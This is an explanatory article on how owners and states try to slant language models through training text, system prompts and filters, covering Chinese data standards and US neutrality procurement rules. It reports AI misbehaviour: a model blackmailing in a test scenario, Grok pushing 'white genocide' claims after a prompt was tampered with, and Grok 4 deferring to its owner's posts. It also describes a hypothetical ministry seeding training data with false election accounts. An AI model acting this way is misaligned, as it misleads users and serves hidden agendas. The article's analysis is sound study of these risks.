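# Training data written to impose an owner's or a state's ideology on AI models

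## How written training text shapes a model, and what counts as imposing an ideology

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. It learns to do this from examples, so whoever chooses the examples has some influence over what it later writes about elections, wars and governments. Developers have mostly chosen them for quality, but some governments and owners now want to choose them for their politics too. China regulates training data, and the United States government has demanded "ideologically neutral" models. Elon Musk announced in 2025 that his company's chatbot, Grok, would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and train on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*.

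Training text is only one of several things that can make a model give a slanted answer, and the text can carry a slant that nobody planned. A slanted answer therefore does not prove that anyone has succeeded in imposing an ideology through training text.

### From collected text to a chatbot

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a better assistant by giving it sample conversations to imitate, then rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training alters the same weights that hold the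 model's knowledge, so it can't be removed like a filter to reveal a neutral model underneath.

Few companies publish how they process their training text. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step for the model of that name. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, very short pages and languages other than English removed 84.6 percent of them, and deleting duplicates cut the remainder to 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted these into 24 topics, including "Politics", and another graded them for quality, which produced 480 subsets that could be sampled at different rates. To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on tests. The final mix held 5.9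 trillion tokens. Programming code went in about three times over, while the share of web pages fell. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, using 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material.

A person can add text, remove it, or change how much it counts at several points. The Olmo team tuned their mixture for areas such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. Someone with other aims could use the same tools to drop one newspaper and repeat another five times. A filter can also have a social effect without having a political purpose. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which quality filters built on Wikipedia and similar pages favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

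### Text that another model wrote

Language models have made it routine to rewrite training text at a scale that would be impractical by hand. A developer gives a model a web page and an instruction to produce a different version. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls these rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora. Its instructions turned pages into mathematical explanations, lists of frequent questions, tables or tutorials. Of the four mixtures tested at the largest budget, the one with 32 percent rewrites produced the model that best predicted general web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) produced 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text, about a twelfth the size of Olmo 3's whole pretraining mix.

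The purpose here is to make up for a shortage of good natural text. But the procedure works the same way whatever the instruction, and asking for a version that flatters a government takes no more work than asking for a tutorial.

Authored training data here means text that people, or a model under instructions, write or rewrite to train a model. Most of it has no political content, but some is meant to shape a model's values. For *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers had one of Google's Gemini models write 2,500 documents intended to make another model associate compassion for sentient beings with being a good assistant. The documents showed welfare-conscious methods producing better results, but none told the reader to care about animals.

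Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has tried something similar on a larger scale. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had a model write documents about the company's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories in which AI systems act well. In a fictional scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent after training on this material. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than the same information recast as chat. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is because models learn most of their factual knowledge from documents.

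It is less clear how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that theirs survived later training, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence across studies as mixed, and cites one study in which the effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason step by step.

Slant can also pass from one model to another by accident. Model-generated text over-represents majority views and loses rare ones, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on it can pick up an exaggerated form of the social biases of the model that generated the text.

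### One answer, several causes

Suppose foreign observers documented ballot stuffing in the last election in Veldonia, an imaginary country. A user asks a chatbot whether the election was fair, and the chatbot replies that the vote was orderly and the result reflected the will of the people.

One explanation is that Veldonia's information ministry commissioned a hundred thousand articles and textbook chapters describing the election as orderly, and the developer added them to the pretraining corpus, perhaps after removing the observers' reports. The model would then learn a false, or at least very one-sided, account of the election. But this could also happen without a plan, if Veldonian newspapers print only the official version and the developer collects them along with everything else.

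The chatbot's answer may also have nothing to do with its training text. Its operator can place instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of the user's question. One line there about the orderly election would be enough to change the answer, and deleting the line would bring the old answer back. Something similar happened in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's statistics. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI reversed the change and said that someone had got round its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

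Prompts can greatly change a model's political answers. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, put 70 political statements to seven commercial models, with and without one of twelve ideological personas in the system prompt. The prompt accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in economic answers and 93 percent in social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent. The prompt's share is high partly because the researchers chose personas with widely different ideologies. In an earlier audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, the model accounted for over 90 percent of the variation. Models therefore differ in their default political answers, but a paragraph of instructions can outweigh those differences.

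Retrieval is another route, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and may just summarise the ministry's pages if those come up first. In *Grok*, a post on a software blog, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, looked for its maker's. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the company had added a line to the prompt telling the model not to do this, and had said that a fix to the model itself was still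 to come.

The remaining two routes are easy to confuse from the outside. With an output filter, the model drafts a reply that mentions the ballot stuffing, and a separate program replaces it with the stock sentence. Anyone who runs the model without that program gets the observers' findings. With refusal training, developers use post-training to teach the model itself to decline the question or recite the stock sentence. The model may still have learned about the ballot stuffing, but it does not normally mention it, and a downloaded copy will behave the same way.

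Tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek point to this last kind of cause. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 through a Microsoft cloud service on 10,030 prompts, chosen because a sister model, R1, tended to censor them. V3 gave a template reply favourable to China in 12.9 percent of cases and refused outright in 0.5 percent. A filter in DeepSeek's own app cannot explain those replies, because the prompts did not pass through the app. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1's written reasoning often contained sensitive keywords that its final answer left out.

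### Imposed and inherited slant

An imposed slant is a political leaning that an owner or state intended and took steps to produce. An inherited slant comes from collected text or ordinary training choices, without anyone intending it. The Veldonian ministry's articles would produce an imposed slant, while a developer who unwittingly collects Veldonian newspapers passes on an inherited one, even if users cannot tell the difference.

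Models often seem to inherit a political slant from their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the openly available training data of three model families and used other language models to classify it. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every sample, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88), in most cases before any post-training. The researchers did not change the data to test whether the models' answers would change too, so the correlation only suggests that the data shaped those answers.

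Post-training can also introduce a leaning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training by asking each which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven were close to neutral beforehand. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-Chinese. Bladon and Bent concede that the earlier versions may have leanings their test didn't detect. Their title also claims more than they measured, because they found the stage at which the slant appeared but not whether anyone intended it.

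State-controlled media are awkward to classify. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that a government that controls its own press may inadvertently shape the text from which foreign models learn. The government certainly intends to slant the news, but this counts as imposing the slant on models only if it publishes with them in mind. Otherwise, the models inherit the slant.

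There is a serious argument that the distinction matters less than it seems. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be neutral, because moderate views are also a political position, saying nothing tends to help the stronger side, and the people who select data and rate answers have their own biases. On this view, someone's choices always shape a model's politics, and the Veldonian ministry differs only in being more open or more thorough.

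But Fisher and colleagues argue for getting closer to neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) proposes measuring an answer's neutrality by how much people on opposing sides approve of it and how equal their approval is. In a study with 7,434 participants, some AI answers on each of the 20 issues tested won high approval from both sides. Both sides might approve of an answer that omits an inconvenient fact, so approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a developer must choose between one side's slant and the other's.

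Deliberate imposition also differs in that the desired answer comes first. The Olmo team set out to raise test scores, and whatever their model says about migration is a by-product. The ministry chooses the sentence it wants and adjusts the training text until the model produces it. New findings about the election cannot change what the model says, because the ministry removes unwelcome reports. Those who impose an ideology often conceal it, since readers discount an answer they know to be official. Secrecy is not essential, though, as Musk announced his plan in public. A goal fixed in advance is also not enough by itself to condemn a project. Anthropic and the animal-welfare researchers both had one, but they published what they did, which at least lets others object.

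### Four questions to ask of any case

Claims about imposed ideology tend to run several questions together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What it would look like for Veldonia |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone intend a slant? | Laws, orders, memos, public statements | The ministry's order to the developer |
| Did they act on the training data? | Company records, staff accounts, the corpus itself | The commissioned articles, found in the corpus |
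| Did the model's answers change? | The same questions before and after, with the same prompt and no web search | An older version mentions the ballot stuffing and a newer one does not |
| Did the data cause the change? | Experiments on copies of a model that differ only in the disputed text | A copy trained without the articles mentions the ballot stuffing |

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Musk's announcement is good evidence of what he wanted, but not of what xAI then did to its data. In the "white genocide" episode, somebody evidently wanted a particular answer and the answers did change, but xAI attributed the change to a prompt.

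The hardest thing to establish is whether particular training text caused a model's answers. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Eddie Yang, one of the researchers on the state-media study, explains the reasoning behind its experiments. If two versions of a model differ only by a small change to the training data, and their answers to the same political question differ systematically, then the added documents are the likely reason. Outsiders can run that experiment on a model they can download and retrain, but not on a commercial one, so Yang's team compared commercial models' answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. That is weaker evidence, because what people write in the two languages also differs in ways unrelated to state media.

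## Chinese rules on what models may learn

China publishes its rules for AI training data, so it is fairly easy to tell whether someone intends a slant in Chinese models. The government wants chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Since 2023 it has extended its rules beyond models' public output to their training data.

### From forbidden answers to forbidden training text

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and they took effect that August. In Digital Watch's English version, Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article's list of forbidden content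 matters more in practice. It covers content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information".

Article 4 mentions training data only to say that providers must try to prevent discrimination when selecting it. Article 7, which deals with training data directly, requires lawful sources, respect for copyright and personal information, and efforts to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. It does not mention socialist values. So in 2023 a developer's political duty concerned the model's answers, and the developer could meet it with an output filter or refusal training, without changing the pretraining text.

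The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the official gazette text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. But a company that plans to launch a chatbot there has to think about the rules early, because repeating pretraining is expensive.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, extended the political test to training data. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the final text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The letters GB/T mark a standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but a company has good reason to follow this one because it supports the filing process through which providers register their services with regulators.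 Its drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and three of the companies it applies to, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

An appendix lists 31 "safety risks". The first eight, grouped as content that violates core socialist values, closely follow Article 4's list of forbidden answers. The appendix applies to training data as well as generated content, so material that a chatbot may not generate should now also be kept out of its training data.

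### Checking sources and filtering text

Under the standard, a developer takes a random sample from each source before collecting data from it. A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must not collect from that source. Otherwise the developer collects the data and samples it again, and must not use the source for training if the second sample is above 5 percent.

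"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly refers to 29 of the 31 risks: the eight under the core-values heading, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of personal rights such as defamation. The other two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A site full of pirated novels would therefore fail, as would a dissident magazine. The political categories are much vaguer than the commercial ones, though. The standard does not define "harming the national image", so providers must decide for themselves what counts.

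The standard requires developers to use several data sources for each language and to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", but it sets no ratio. CSET's translator notes that "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

The developer must then filter all the collected data, using keywords, classification models, human spot checks or other methods. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk under the core-values heading and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The developer should update the list at least once a week.

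These are the main pass marks:

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5 percent violating content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent clean |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent clean |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent clean |
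| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

Suppose a developer is considering two Chinese-language news sites and samples 400 articles from each. On the first site, 26 articles (6.5 percent) contain listed content, mostly reports on protests that the reviewers class as undermining social stability. The developer has to reject the whole site, including the 374 sampled articles that broke no rule. On the second site, 14 articles (3.5 percent) contain listed content. The developer collects all 60,000 of its articles, samples them again, finds listed content in 3.8 percent of the new sample, and then filters the collection.

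The articles remaining after filtering join a training set of two million documents. An evaluator reads 4,000 of these documents and may find listed content in at most 160. Software checks at least 200,000 and may flag at most 2 percent. The second site's articles would have failed the software check without filtering, since 3.8 percent is nearly twice the limit. The 5 percent ceiling therefore determines which sources a developer may use, but the final training set must be cleaner.

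The source check is fairly rough. With a sample of 400, a site where 6 percent of articles contain listed content would pass nearly one time in four. The result also depends on what else a site publishes. A small political magazine could lose all its text, while a large portal that carries the same political articles among thousands of celebrity stories would lose only the articles that the filter catches.

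### Questions a model must answer

The standard also requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 questions for testing the finished model. The questions must cover all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must avoid all of those risks. Developers must also bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", so accuracy is judged partly by prevailing opinion.

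For refusals, the provider prepares two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse because they are obviously extreme or obviously invite forbidden content. The other contains questions it should answer, which must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A question about how the National People's Congress elects the president would belong in this second bank.

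A model that refused to discuss Chinese politics would therefore fail. Out of 300 questions from the second bank, it may refuse no more than 15. Its answers must still not harm the national image or undermine social stability, so the developer has to teach it acceptable replies. This gives developers a reason to prefer official-sounding answers to refusals. *R1dacted* found that DeepSeek-V3 gave template replies far more often than outright refusals, which fits that incentive, although the tests came before the standard took effect.

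### What the companion standard adds

Another standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail. CSET's English translation, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), is of a March 2024 draft, because CSET had not found a public copy of the final version. The final Chinese text, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), took effect on the same day as GB/T 45654 and keeps the draft's division into collecting, preprocessing and using data.

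The draft's list of violating content has the same 29 categories as the final GB/T 45654. Under the core-values heading it names:

- incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- content that endangers national security and interests or harms the image of the state
- separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- terrorism or extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity or pornography
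- false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit.

CSET says the draft includes censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. The list does not mention criticism of the party, but an official could easily class such criticism as harming the state's image or undermining social stability.

The draft also requires each document to carry a note of its source, and requires the developer to record whether the document contains violating content. Inspectors then take at least 100 documents and check that these records exist. A company that followed the draft would have good evidence of how it had screened its training data, but would not have to publish any of it.

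### Removing text and supplying it

The filtering rules require developers to remove text. Neither GB/T 45654 nor the draft of its companion requires them to commission articles praising the government or to add official newspapers to the corpus. Removing text can still slant a model, because if a developer deletes one side of an argument, the model learns mostly from the other. But other people wrote the remaining text for their own reasons, so it was not written as training data.

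The standard comes closer to calling for new text in post-training. Among other methods, it suggests fine-tuning the model on annotated examples meant to make its answers safer. A reviewer other than the annotator must approve each example. The standard lets the developer decide whether annotators write the preferred answers to political questions themselves. If they do, those answers are authored training data.

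A state-backed body also supplies text for pretraining. The Cyber Security Association of China released the first version of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus in December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. Version 4.0 followed on 15 September 2026. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), which relays the association's announcement, gives its size as 120 gigabytes. The association worked under the internet regulator's guidance, together with the national computer emergency response centre and companies including Baidu, the speech-technology firm iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Anyone who registers and passes an identity check can download the data or request it.

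The announcement describes the data as high-quality, trustworthy and strictly processed, but does not list the sources or explain how the association chose them. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, also gave no breakdown in its report, which 网易 reposted as *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026). Official newspapers might make up most of the corpus or very little of it. The announcement shows that the state helps to supply training text, but not whether that text is any more favourable to the government than other Chinese web pages that have passed the same filters.

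The corpus is also small, at 120 gigabytes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, has a separate collection with a similar name, CCI 4.0. Its *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* lists 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages, about 43 times as much. If the 120 gigabytes are plain uncompressed text, they hold roughly 40 billion Chinese characters, which would be less than one percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. A developer could give them more weight by repeating them or by saving them for midtraining.

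Neither report mentions any duty to use the corpus, but developers have a practical reason to use it, since already cleaned text is less likely to fail the sampling checks. The emergency response centre helped produce the corpus and write GB/T 45654, so it should know what text will pass the checks.

### Socialist values in the training data of AI companions

The rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners, go furthest in applying official values to training data. The regulator published a draft in December 2025. According to the English summary in GMT8 Press' *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025), the draft required developers to train on data that agreed with core socialist values and reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". A developer can try to meet the first half of this requirement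 by deleting text, but must include a particular kind of text to meet the second. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called it a major challenge to turn the requirement into concrete steps a company could follow.

Five government bodies issued the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has translated them in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 11 requires data for pretraining and fine-tuning to have a lawful source and to meet the requirements of the law and of core socialist values. The article no longer mentions traditional culture, so a developer can now comply by removing text without adding any. It also requires providers to assess the safety of synthetic data before training on it, which would cover the kind of rewritten text that many developers now use.

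Article 11 is narrower than GB/T 45654 but has more legal force because it is part of a binding regulation. It applies the values test to the training data itself, which the 2023 measures did not do. It covers only services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, provided they involve no such relationship. Still, a company that built its companion app and its general assistant on one pretrained model would probably have to apply the rule to the pretraining text they share. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that providers of companion services must still meet the training-data duties in the 2023 measures.

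Article 8 also adds to the list of forbidden output "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own version. A developer who filtered such accounts out of training data as well could discard a good deal of serious history.

### Enforcement

These texts show what the Chinese government asks of companies, but not how far companies comply. CSET considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. It bases this doubt on companies' incentives and gives no example of a company ignoring the rules.

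The way the checks work gives some support to that doubt. Evaluators rely heavily on the provider's records and read only a tiny part of the data themselves. A Chinese training set of 9.7 billion documents, as many as Olmo 3's developers had after removing duplicates, could pass the software check with about 190 million violating documents in it. A model might therefore learn a good deal about forbidden subjects from a training set that met the standard, so tests of what Chinese models know cannot by themselves show whether their developers complied.

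The rules on human-like services come with more supervision. A provider must assess its service at launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider handled its training data. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a provider that has not done the assessment properly. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are very small for a large technology company, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service.

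Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the standards institute listed first among the drafters of GB/T 45654, said that the authorities still needed to work out the supervision in more detail and write supporting standards (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

The most direct evidence of what companies do comes from the regulator, which has an interest in reporting success. In September 2026 it announced that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had "tightened review of training and output content", according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The announcement was about a campaign against false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. Xinhua did not mention political text or give figures for what the companies had removed from their training data.

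## United States demands for ideologically neutral models

The United States government has set political conditions on the models it buys for its own use, whereas China's rules apply to companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public. President Donald Trump set these conditions in *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which he signed on 23 July 2025. In it, he accepts that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models on the private market, but holds that it must not buy any that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

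### Two principles and an exception

The order allows agencies to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user has asked for such a judgment or it is "readily accessible" to them.

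The rule bans developers from encoding judgments only if they do so "intentionally." A developer has not broken it if its model leans left only because the web pages it learned from do. An agency that suspected a breach would need evidence of the developer's intent, such as its instructions to the people who rated the model's answers.

Under the exception for prompted judgments, a user who asks for a speech against a carbon tax should get one. It is harder to tell when a judgment is "readily accessible", because the order doesn't define the term. The best clue is in its instructions to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that had to write the detailed rules. They describe the principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and let vendors meet it by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. On that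 reading, a developer could tell its model to favour free markets as long as it didn't keep the instruction secret. The model might still fail the first part of the principle, because a model that openly argues for free markets is hardly a "neutral, nonpartisan tool".

The White House gives three examples of the problem, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes the first case to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, but gives no evidence that the cause was training rather than, for example, a hidden prompt. Two of the three cases involve pictures, although the principles cover only language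 models.

### What agencies must request

OMB's director issued the detailed rules in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, which must give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

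Agencies must request four things from each vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this documentation. Vendors don't have to disclose which texts a model learned from, because they can supply a model card without a data card. Vought notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card.

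An agency can request more information when it needs greater assurance, for instance about a chatbot that will talk to the public. It can ask about system prompts, content filters, and any steps in pretraining or post-training that affect factual accuracy. It can also ask whether the developer did any training abroad or changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which might reveal a model altered to satisfy Chinese regulators. But agencies should avoid, where practical, making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights.

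Agencies can also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memorandum gives the example of prompt pairs, which are two requests that differ only in their political direction. A tester might ask for the best case for raising the minimum wage and then for the best case against it. If the model argues the first enthusiastically and fills the second with warnings, it treats the two sides differently. The memorandum sets no pass mark for such tests, whereas the Chinese standard sets a percentage for almost every check.

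Agencies should make these requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor must then pay the cost of taking the model out of service. The rules exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them there too. They also exempt models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, though the agency should still do its own check before use.

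### The Department of Energy's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, turns the principles into contract terms. It took effect on 8 May, about two months after OMB's deadline for updating procedures, and covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now it excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

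The letter quotes the principles much as OMB wrote them, but the attached clause, which contractors must accept, is stricter. It says a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. Users can still request a particular perspective, but the clause drops the exception for "readily accessible" judgments, so a vendor could not excuse a slanted system prompt by publishing it. The main test also no longer depends on intent, so a slant the model learned from the web would break the contract, as would a deliberate one.

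Contractors must test for ideological bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check again every year. They must also give advance notice of major changes to training data sources that are likely to affect neutrality or accuracy, to the extent that they know of the changes and can disclose them. If the Department of Energy finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense, through steps that include "model or configuration adjustments". A contractor that misses the deadline for fixing a breach may lose payment, get a bad mark on its performance record, and have its contract terminated.

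### GSA's drafts and final clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its wording matters more than any single department's. In March 2026 it circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that kept the reference to DEI but dropped both of the order's exceptions. The clause also let the government test models against its own benchmarks without showing those benchmarks to the contractor.

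GSA published a second draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that it no longer named DEI but was stricter in requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles, since the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to follow them. They add that the government would now have to reveal its benchmarks if it used the results against a contractor. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that the new draft would also bar contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through "training data selection", fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts.

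GSA then dropped most of this. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported that the final clause omitted the ban on partisan judgments and nearly every mention of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft, and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

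| Document | Political requirement | What it requires about training |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional partisan judgments, unless users request them or can readily see them | Developers must follow the principles |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | A summary if the vendor's card includes one, and more on request |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | No intentional partisan judgments, with no exceptions | Existing documents on request |
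| Energy clause, May 2026 | No default answers that favour a party or viewpoint | Notice of major changes to data sources |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No intentional partisan judgments | No use of data selection to embed them |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No outright ban, but the government may test for ideological content | Reasonable efforts to train for accuracy and objectivity |

The best-known federal break with an AI company was over how its model could be used, rather than whether the model was neutral. Early in 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and nearly a dozen quickly did. The order followed a dispute with the Pentagon over using Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to joint comments that the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy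 Information Center sent to the General Services Administration that April. The four advocacy groups cite the episode as political pressure through purchasing, but they give no example of an agency refusing or ending a contract because a model was not neutral.

### What the rules reach

These rules govern purchases and mostly concern vendors' documents and models' answers. The Chinese standard makes developers check their sources before training on them, whereas no American agency samples a vendor's training data. The order, the memorandum and the two final clauses do not require developers to include or leave out any particular text.

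If the Department of Energy found that a chatbot described one party's energy policy warmly but added many caveats to the other's, the vendor could add a line to the system prompt, repeat some of the post-training, or rebalance the pretraining corpus. Any of these would satisfy the department's clause if it worked, and most vendors would presumably start with the prompt because changing it takes almost no work. If the clause instead regulated training data, changing the prompt would not be enough. A change to the pretraining data would also usually affect every customer, because they share the same pretrained model, while a prompt can apply to the department alone.

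GSA's June draft would have come closest to imposing such a duty, but the government would have struggled to enforce it. Letson and colleagues note that contractors did not have to disclose trade secrets, source code or weights. Officials could have tested a model's answers, but they could not have told from a slanted answer whether anyone chose the data for political reasons. Developers often drop and reweight sources to raise quality, and officials would have needed internal records to distinguish that from a political choice. The draft did not clearly entitle the government to see those records.

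A rule about a model's answers can still influence its training. GSA's final clause covers how a contractor "trains" a model as well as how it configures one. A vendor that expects frequent political tests may also prefer to change the model once rather than adjust prompts for each agency.

### Can a government require neutrality without imposing a view?

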